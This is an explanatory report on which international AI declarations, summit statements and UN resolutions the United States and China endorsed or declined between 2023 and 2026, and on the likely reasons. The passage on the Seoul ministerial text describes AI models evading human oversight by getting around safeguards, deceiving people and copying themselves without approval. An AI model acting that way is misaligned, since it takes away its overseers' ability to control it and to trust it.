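# US and Chinese signatures and refusals on AI declarations, 2023–2026

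## What endorsing an AI text means, and which texts each state endorsed

Since early 2023, governments have issued joint declarations, statements and resolutions on artificial intelligence. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a general AI summit, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and each summit produced at least one text for participants to support. Separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were held in The Hague in February 2023, then in Seoul and in A Coruña, Spain. The United Nations General Assembly has adopted resolutions on civilian AI, military AI and autonomous weapons. The presidents of the United States and China also discussed AI with each other in 2024 and 2026. Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models are American or Chinese, so people tend to check first whether those two states back a new text.

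To endorse a text means here that the host or sponsor lists the state as a supporter. News reports usually write "signed", even when no one physically signed anything. All of these texts are non-binding, so they create no obligation under international law. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, still treats endorsement as an indicator of how far states will accept limits on military AI.

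### How a state backs a non-binding text

A state can endorse an AI text in six ways, listed here from most to least commitment: agreeing a joint statement, co-sponsoring a UN resolution, joining a host's list of endorsers, voting for a resolution, letting a resolution pass by consensus, and appearing in the other side's account of a meeting. The ranking is based on how much the state had to do and how easily it could later claim that the words were someone else's. It is unofficial, and the order of the middle items is debatable.

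A joint statement does best on both counts. Two governments agree on one wording and publish it together, each can block any phrase, and neither can hide among other signatories. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping came close to this in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each published a readout, a government's own account of a meeting. According to both, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Readouts that match on a point are worth nearly as much as a joint statement, because each government has put that point on record in its own name.

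Sponsors of a UN resolution put their names to a draft before the General Assembly acts on it. The UN distinguishes the states that table a draft from additional sponsors, which add their names later. The United States helped table *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which became Resolution 78/265 in March 2024, and the UN record lists China as an additional sponsor. China helped table *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which became Resolution 78/311 that July, and the United States did not. Tabling requires more of a state than joining later, because the original group writes the opening text and has to defend it in negotiation, but additional sponsors also choose to add their names.

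Summits mostly record endorsements on a list kept by the host, and the effort behind each name varies a good deal. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the member states of the European Union held a written vote on whether to endorse the non-binding closing statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the procedure opened on 5 February, needed two extensions, and closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. The process at Bletchley was looser. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists countries under the words "The countries represented were", which does not separate attending the summit from supporting its declaration.

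Lists of endorsers can also change after a summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the event. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the endorsers of the third REAIM text "as of today", and it has more names than RSIS counted three weeks after the summit. Copies of the same list can differ by a name or two. *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts one more supporter of the Paris statement than the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Neither discrepancy involves the United States or China, but a state's absence from a list shows only that it had not joined by the date of that copy.

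A vote in favour of a UN resolution comes next, though it could arguably rank level with a place on a host's list. It is the best documented form of support, because the UN publishes how each member voted in a recorded vote. Resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, where every member state has a seat and which handles disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly, so most of them produce two sets of votes. A yes vote is worth less because it requires little of the state. Somebody else wrote the text, the vote takes place whether or not the state wants it, and a delegate can vote yes and then read out reservations.

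Consensus requires even less of a state, because a state that stays silent is counted as part of it, whereas silence keeps a state off a host's list. The Assembly adopts a text by consensus when no member calls for a vote, as happened on 1 July 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The adoption alone shows that Washington did not object strongly enough to force a vote on the Chinese-backed draft. It does not show whether Washington liked the text, since governments let resolutions through for many reasons, including not wanting to be the lone opponent.

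The other side's readout is the weakest evidence that a state endorsed a text, because that state did not write it. After Xi and President Donald Trump met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and according to the American account, both sides agreed to the term. The Chinese statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Both governments are therefore on record as agreeing to a dialogue, but the American account is the only evidence that China accepted the term "super intelligence".

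### Declining, staying away and lacking an invitation

A state declines a text when it has the chance to endorse it and does not. China did so at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China sent a government delegation and attended the ministerial dialogue, but chose not to support the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. Five months later, Vice President JD Vance attended the Paris summit, but the United States, like Britain, did not sign its statement (DW, 2025).

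At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, the organisers did not invite Russia, Ukraine did not attend, and Israel attended without signing, according to TechSpot's *Over 60 nations agree to address concerns over AI*. Of these three states, only Israel declined to sign. TechSpot also reports that every other attendee signed, but this is less certain, because Courthouse News reported on the closing day that twenty of the attending states had not joined, for reasons that were not yet clear. Both reports could be right if all but Israel joined within days, though that would be a lot of late signatories. On a summit's closing day, outside observers cannot tell whether a state that has not signed has refused or is still waiting for an answer from its capital.

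A state can also endorse a text with little presence at the meeting. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports one participant's impression that there was almost no Chinese participation in New Delhi, but India lists China as an endorser.

China's absence from the two texts of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 (a different meeting from the military one in September) is harder to classify. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. The leaders' text lists ten countries and the European Union. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), exactly the same eleven governments took part in a closed session with AI companies on the second day at Bletchley. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but was not in that session, so its absence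 from the Seoul leaders' text looks more like a result of who took part than a refusal. The ministers' text includes India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Bletchley names. That makes a deliberate omission more likely, though the list cannot prove it.

Every member may vote at the UN, so invitations are not an issue. A state that does not back a resolution can vote against it, abstain, or not vote. The first two are ways of declining and require a delegate to be present. Not voting is closer to staying away, and it is common. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) records 27 members as not voting when the full Assembly voted on military AI in December 2024.

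### Frontier AI, catastrophic harm and human control

The governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", as well as certain single-purpose systems with harmful capabilities. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. Models that qualified in November 2023 are far behind those that qualify now, and a government that endorsed the term then did not commit itself to a view of any particular system.

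Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. It can result from misuse, such as using AI to build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a large cyberattack, from accidents, or from loss of human control over AI systems. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" but sets no threshold for it. The Seoul Ministerial Statement uses the word "severe" instead and gives as examples models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

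In the texts on weapons, human control is the principle that a person, not an AI system, takes a given decision. Versions of the principle differ in which decisions they cover and how strongly they are worded, so a state can sincerely back one and reject another. Biden and Xi applied it only to the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons in general, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains. The REAIM texts have softer wording. The 2023 one calls on states to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI, and a commander could meet that standard by answering afterwards for a machine's choice. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the Blueprint as asking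 for "an appropriate human involvement".

In discussions of frontier AI, "loss of control" means that a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it, which can happen whatever rules a government has made about who makes decisions. A state's support for human control over nuclear launches is therefore weak evidence that it worries about AI systems escaping oversight.

### The texts and the two positions

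The table lists the main texts in date order. Where a UN entry reads "neither opposed nor abstained", the state is not on the lists of opponents and abstainers, so it either voted yes or did not vote. A yes vote is much more likely, since large states seldom miss a recorded vote.

| Text and date | Forum | US position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 16 February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
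| Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | UN General Assembly | Original sponsor | Additional sponsor |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Endorsed | Not on the list |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Endorsed | Not on the list |
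| Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Not an original sponsor; let it pass by consensus | Original sponsor |
| Blueprint for Action, 10 September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Endorsed | Declined |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions, 16 November 2024 | Bilateral meeting, Lima | Affirmed in its own readout | Affirmed in its own readout |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | UN General Assembly | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
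| Resolution 79/239 on military AI, 24 December 2024 | UN General Assembly | Did not oppose (committee vote) | Neither opposed nor abstained (committee vote) |
| Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, 11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Declined | Endorsed |
| Resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons, late 2025 | UN General Assembly | Voted against (committee vote) | Voted against or abstained |
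| Pathways to Action, 5 February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration, 18–19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Trump–Xi summit statements, 25–26 September 2026 | Bilateral meeting | Own readout: AI-incident channel and "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Own readout: "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |

The summit rows are the best supported. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the US and China under "Endorsing countries", and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported the same when the declaration came out, a day after the summit closed. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) announced the Hague text. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* listed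 both states among the signatories, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reported that every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia endorsed it. Reuters covered the later REAIM summits in Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* and Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS gives the same positions for all three REAIM summits.

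China and the United States very probably both voted yes in committee on what became Resolution 79/239. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists North Korea and Russia as the only votes against. Its alphabetical list of abstainers begins with Belarus and Ethiopia, so China did not abstain. The Netherlands and South Korea, the states behind the REAIM summits, sponsored the resolution, and the United States had endorsed their Blueprint weeks before.

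Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States opposed two texts in committee on 6 November 2025. One became Resolution 80/23, on nuclear weapons, and the other followed up on the previous year's military AI resolution. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against Resolution 80/23 or abstained.

Both states clearly backed the Hague call, the Bletchley Declaration, Resolution 78/265, the human-control point of the Biden–Xi meeting and the New Delhi Declaration, and they very likely backed Resolution 79/239. In September 2026 the two governments also confirmed the same dialogue under different names.

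Of the two states, only the United States backed the two Seoul summit texts and the Blueprint for Action. The same is almost certainly true of the resolution on autonomous weapons. All four texts date from 2024.

Of the two states, only China endorsed the Paris statement. Resolution 78/311 partly fits this pattern, since China was a sponsor and the United States at least accepted it.

Neither the United States nor China backed Resolution 80/23 or the Pathways to Action, which came within about three months of each other. Both governments did not endorse the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, but two weeks later they endorsed the declaration in New Delhi.

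## The Bletchley and Seoul texts on catastrophic harm

The United States and China both endorsed the first summit text on frontier AI. Governments agreed to it at Bletchley Park on the summit's opening day, 1 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Six months later, governments at the AI Seoul Summit produced two more texts, one of which described the worst dangers in much more detail. China's name is on neither. China may not have meant much by accepting the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, or it may have stayed out of the Seoul texts for reasons unrelated to the added detail.

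### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

Most of the risks in the Bletchley Declaration are everyday ones. It lists bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content among the issues to address, and calls all of them critically important. It then discusses the dangers of frontier AI in a separate paragraph. Its definition of frontier AI also covers some narrow systems, which might include a program that only designs molecules.

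The word "catastrophic" occurs once, in that paragraph's sentence about the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The governments described the unintentional kind of harm as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users want, so the phrase is a diplomatic way of referring to loss of control. The governments added that such risks are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that frontier models may also amplify disinformation.

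The declaration does not mention weapons or military uses of AI, and "biotechnology" could refer to an engineered pathogen or a laboratory accident. The governments gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one might come, so endorsing the sentence does not show whether a government thought the danger remote or close. Still, a host drafting for 28 countries would probably have cut the word "catastrophic" if Washington or Beijing had refused to accept it.

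The governments committed themselves to little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, mainly through shared scientific research, and to meet again in 2024. Each would build its own risk-based policies, which could include tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. They also recognised that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, which left Washington and Beijing free to regulate as they liked. The text, about two pages long, uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

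The wording on companies is slightly firmer. The governments gave developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the declaration as a call on developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing. That slightly overstates it, since the governments named no body to receive the models.

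### China at Bletchley

Greg Clark, an MP in the governing Conservative Party who chaired the Commons science committee, supported Britain's decision to include China. PoliticsHome quoted him as calling the summit a success and applauding the fact that the Chinese had signed alongside the Americans. Asked how the countries would work together, Clark said that was "the next step".

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation's public appearances. He spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, and a photograph published with NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) shows the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, listening to him. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK, reports that Wu promised China would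 work with Western governments to manage the risk.

Chinese accounts had a different emphasis. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the delegation called for cooperation on safety and a larger role for developing countries in governing AI. Yuan, who relayed Xinhua's coverage for the technology news service JW Insights, wrote that the delegation also promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched two weeks earlier at its Belt and Road Forum, and planned bilateral talks with other governments. Beijing could therefore use Bletchley for at least two purposes, to discuss safety with the West and to present itself as the advocate of countries with little say in governing AI. The declaration suited the second purpose too, because the governments welcomed policies that would help developing countries build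 their own AI capacity. China's endorsement does not show which purpose mattered more. In *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, written for *Time*, Henshall (2023) judged China's involvement significant but saw open questions about its cooperation with the United States.

On the second day Britain convened a smaller group. It published a list of "like-minded" participants that omitted China, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain would not explain why China was not joining the senior meeting. The next day China's science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, which nobody had reported until then.

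These accounts are consistent if the second day had two meetings, with the UK government's list covering the session on safety testing between leaders and AI companies, and China's claim referring to a meeting of ministers. This fits CSIS's statement that the organisers of both summits invited China only to the ministerial part. Attendance on the second day did not affect the declaration, which governments had already agreed on the first day with China present.

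### The two texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain, the co-hosts of the next summit, again held a small session and a large one, but this time each produced its own text. The small session came first, with leaders meeting online on 21 May 2024. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported the day before that the organisers had invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of several international organisations, but not China. The South Korean presidential office put it more tactfully, saying that China did not plan to take part in the online session but would send a representative to the ministers' meeting (Michigan Public, 2024).

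The South Korean hosts and every government on that guest list endorsed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, and no other government did. The organisers never invited China, so it did not decline the declaration.

The leaders' text is a poor test of concern about catastrophic harm. It contains neither "catastrophic" nor "severe". The leaders supported a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process and pledged to promote "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". In an annex, they said they intended to build a network for AI safety science among "key partners", who might share information about models' capabilities and risks, and they endorsed research security practices, which usually means protecting research from theft and foreign interference. China would have been an odd fit for this text even if it had been invited. American support for the text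 shows that the Biden administration wanted to cooperate closely with its allies on safety testing, but is much weaker evidence of how it rated the worst risks.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May is the Seoul text that addresses catastrophic harm. Ministers met in person, and 27 countries and the European Union endorsed the statement. It built on Bletchley in four ways.

The Seoul ministerial statement names chemical and biological weapons as a danger. The Bletchley Declaration had gone no further than biotechnology. Under the Seoul statement, a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using these weapons, or the means to deliver them. The statement ties this risk to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states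 to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The clause covers terrorists and other private groups, but not a state's use of AI in its own weapons programme. It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

Where the Bletchley text has "issues of control", the Seoul ministers described how control might be lost, with models evading human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting themselves without explicit human approval. They considered a model's "propensity" to do these things as well as its ability. A model may be able to deceive its testers and never do it, or may do it readily without instruction. The ministers wanted more empirical data on such behaviour and accepted that governments and developers have to prevent the "misalignment" of these systems as well as their misuse.

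The Seoul ministers listed factors that an assessment might consider, including the strength of a model's safeguards against attack, the uses and misuses its developer could foresee, and how many people the model reaches. They did not set any thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, a UK government press release, announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' text is more cautious. In it, they planned to work with companies and researchers on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

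At Bletchley the duty to test had rested with companies, but in Seoul the ministers recognised their own "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and to work together on testing guidelines through their safety institutes or similar bodies. This was the most demanding passage in the statement for countries with their own frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China. However, the ministers limited their planned frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" models, which would exclude a model kept for military use.

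The examples in the Seoul text suggest that it was not a retreat from Bletchley, although "severe" is a milder word than "catastrophic". Chemical and biological weapons and self-copying models are close to the worst cases that anyone in the field discusses, and the United States endorsed a statement that names each of them.

### Why China is missing from the ministers' list

China attended the Seoul summit. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists it among the participating governments, and *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names it among the governments at the ministers' sessions. The British press release reports that Chinese officials, academics, civil society groups and leading companies were at the summit, and that China "engaged"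 in that day's talks on safety.

China almost certainly did not sign the ministers' statement either. The British, Japanese and Australian governments each published the list of endorsers within two days of the meeting, and all three lists omit China. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was present but not part of the agreements, and Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported that it took part in the talks and did not sign. The exception is the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024), which reported that Chinese representatives and China-based companies "signed ministerial and business statements". The companies did sign something, which may be the source of the confusion, but the official lists are stronger evidence about the ministers' statement.

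Of the twenty governments on Britain's list of participants, all but China endorsed the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland did not endorse it either, but neither is on the British or the Japanese list of participants, so they were probably not there. Eight countries, including Chile and Kenya, endorsed the statement without appearing on the British list. The hosts therefore seem to have accepted endorsements quite freely, and it is hard to see how a government with an official in the room could have missed the chance to endorse it.

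According to the programme, also published by the UK government as *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), representatives of 30 countries were to attend the ministers' session. The 28 countries from Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand, the two newcomers among the Seoul endorsers, make exactly 30, so Brazil and Ireland may have had seats too. If Ireland attended without endorsing the statement, the wording is very unlikely to be the reason, because the European Union, of which it is a member, endorsed it. An absence from the list could sometimes be an administrative error. That explanation is much less convincing for China, which had six months' notice of the meeting and whose omission reporters noticed within hours.

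Nobody involved gave a reason, and neither MLex nor Landi reported one. The British government ended its press release by looking forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". The next day in the House of Commons, the opposition's Chris Bryant asked the technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, to "clear up" whether China had signed. According to the transcript in Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Bhatti's reply covered cancer scans, election security and investment in data centres, but not China. Britain had said just as little about the second day at Bletchley, and a host that wants China to come back has good reason not to publicise its refusals.

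The narrow format of the leaders' session fully explains China's absence from the leaders' text, but it is a poor explanation for its absence from the ministers' statement. It might have had an indirect effect, because the ministers' statement built on priorities "discussed on day 1" and described the ministers' task as turning those priorities into action. Beijing was thus asked to help carry out the conclusions of a meeting to which it had not been invited, and a government that cares about its standing could well resent that. But 17 of the 27 countries that endorsed the statement had not been at the leaders' session either, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, none of which likes the G7 setting its agenda.

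The more specific wording is a better candidate, though some parts are more plausible obstacles than others. The weapons clause probably was not one, since China is a party to both conventions and voted for Resolution 1540, and the clause concerns private groups. The idea of thresholds did not seem to alarm Chinese industry either. The day before the ministers met, sixteen companies, at least one of them Chinese, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to publish thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Beijing could have discouraged a Chinese company from signing and evidently did not, although a company's promise about its own products does not bind any ministry.

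That leaves the passages on government action, which cover outside evaluation of models developed at home and joint testing through safety institutes. At the time, according to Bhatti, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union had such institutes, and their leaders had agreed the previous day to link them in a network without China. Beijing may not have wanted to encourage foreign-designed tests of Chinese models, or to join a testing effort whose core members had already organised themselves. China could object to who does the testing while fully accepting that the dangers are real. No document confirms this explanation, and the ministers' wording is soft enough that China could have endorsed it without changing anything.

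Beijing may also have preferred other forums. *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (Trivium China, 2024) likened China's attitude to that of a guest who comes to the party but won't have fun. China was then sponsoring its own UN resolution on AI capacity-building, and it had less to gain from a text written by Britain and South Korea. But China endorsed the statement of the next summit in the series, in Paris, which weakens this account. The Paris statement contained far less about severe risks, which supports the view that the wording explains China's decision at Seoul, though the two summits also differed in other ways.

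On this evidence, China declined the ministers' statement. The passages on evaluation and testing are the most likely reason, with perhaps slightly better than even odds. A draft with Chinese amendments or a memoir by a member of the delegation could overturn that estimate. There is much less evidence that China rejected the statement's account of the dangers. Its delegate had endorsed the general version of that account at Bletchley, and no Chinese official is on record disputing the detailed version.

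## Why the US refused the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi one

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, China endorsed the closing statement and the United States declined it, reversing their positions at the Seoul summit nine months earlier. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The Paris statement contained very little about AI risk, so contempt for that risk does not easily explain the American refusal, although Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. The clauses that reporters identified as the American complaint are mostly missing from the New Delhi declaration, which the same administration accepted.

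### What the Paris statement contained

France had turned the summit series away from safety before Vance arrived. According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to project optimism about AI, and the "action" in the summit's name meant adopting the technology. The Paris summit also drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder than at Bletchley, where Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries.

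The Paris statement, reproduced in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with a note that it covers only civilian uses of AI. Its endorsers set six priorities. They wanted to make AI accessible enough to narrow digital divides, and to keep it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" in line with international frameworks. They also wanted to help innovation while avoiding market concentration, steer AI towards good jobs, make it sustainable, and strengthen cooperation on international governance.

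Few new projects came with these priorities. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI projects. The endorsers also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

The passage on governance was more contentious. The endorsers called for a "global reflection" covering safety, sustainable development, humanitarian and human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN members had already promised these in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

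The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the endorsers praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means false and misleading content. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they did not promise any testing. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before Paris, but the statement contains none. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign such a vague text, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

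### The evidence for Washington's reasons

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales. Everything known about those reasons comes from other people.

Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which appears to reproduce a Financial Times report, cites an official who attended the talks and whose country endorsed the statement. The official said that language around multilateralism had put the Americans off. According to what seems to be a Times report carried by the site Storyfa, the United States had pushed to remove the wording on open and inclusive AI, sustainability and international frameworks. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* also mentions American concerns about "sustainable and inclusive AI".

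Think tanks added little independent evidence. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the focus on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI, a London defence institute, described the American refusal in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* as "widely speculated" to be partly about diversity and inclusivity. Both institutes may have been relying on press reports.

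All of this evidence is second-hand. The official in the Financial Times story was unnamed, came from a government on the other side of the argument, and was describing someone else's motives. The Times' claim is somewhat better evidence because it concerns what American negotiators did, but the paper gives no source. Still, the accounts agree quite well, and none of them includes an American objection to the wording on safety.

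Vance's speech is the best first-hand evidence of what the administration thought that day. In Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), a transcript, he told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He then made four points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the first choice of other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
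- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship.
- The administration would pursue AI growth that created jobs for American workers.

Several of his complaints bear directly on the text his government declined. He attacked governments and nonprofit organisations for pushing "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, and the statement included gender equality and inclusion. He complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids, which conflicts with the statement's pledge on sustainability. He harshly criticised European rules that make American companies police "so-called misinformation", and information integrity was the one danger the Paris endorsers had singled out. No press report gives the information integrity clause as a reason for the refusal, but it is a plausible one.

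Other parts of the statement should have suited him. He had no obvious quarrel with avoiding market concentration, since he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to keep out competitors. He was also open to some international rules, and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it.

Vance also warned against partnership with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said working with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, notes that China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away. Reluctance to be listed alongside China is a weak explanation for the US refusal, because the same administration endorsed the New Delhi statement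 alongside China.

His scorn for safety is good evidence of the administration's attitude in early 2025, but it explains little about the refusal because the statement contained hardly any safety language to object to.

Timing probably mattered too. Trump had been president for 16 days when EU member states began their written vote on the statement, so other governments must have settled much of the text before his officials could influence it. It is easier for a new administration to refuse a draft at that stage than to rewrite it.

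### Britain's opposite complaint

Britain also declined to sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Those agreements make it unlikely that Britain objected to the statement's environmental language.

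Some people doubted the British government's explanation for not signing. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The Financial Times story quotes a person close to the government who thought the wording "too restrictive", nearly the opposite of the official explanation. *AI summit in Paris*, from the German technology news service heise online, cites reports that the government saw little sense in a joint declaration without the US, the leading AI power, and did not want to oppose Washington. Downing Street denied following the US, and the Irish Examiner quotes the prime minister's spokesperson as being "not aware of the US reasons or position".

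Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its official explanation for refusing the Paris statement, which was that the text fell short on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration has no passage on global governance and does not mention national security, so the same objections should have led Britain to refuse it too. A wish to avoid a public split with Washington in the first weeks of Trump's term would explain both decisions, though no British official has admitted to it.

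Some other governments from Bletchley are also missing from the Paris list, and RUSI says they refused. In the Digital Watch Observatory's copy, they are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. They may not all have considered the text and rejected it, since the French presidency expected that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit.

### What China got from the Paris statement

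Chinese officials do not seem to have explained their endorsement in any detail. The BBC, Guardian and Financial Times reports list China among the supporters, but none quotes a Chinese official on the reasons. The remaining evidence is the text itself, which offered Beijing many benefits.

The Paris statement stressed the need to help developing countries build AI capacity, the subject of a UN resolution China had sponsored seven months earlier. It placed future governance talks at the UN, where China has a vote and cannot be left out of a leaders' session. It favoured open AI models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Silicon Valley with an open model weeks before. It listed the 2025 World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai, among the next milestones for international work on AI. It had no passage like Seoul's on outside evaluation of domestically developed models.

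In endorsing the statement, China accepted some language it does not usually volunteer, such as AI that is "human rights based" and transparent, but the statement had no way to enforce it. China's endorsement is therefore easy to explain without reference to AI risk. That does not mean Beijing had lost interest in the subject. CSIS notes that China had announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though it does not work quite like the American or British institutes.

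### The New Delhi Declaration

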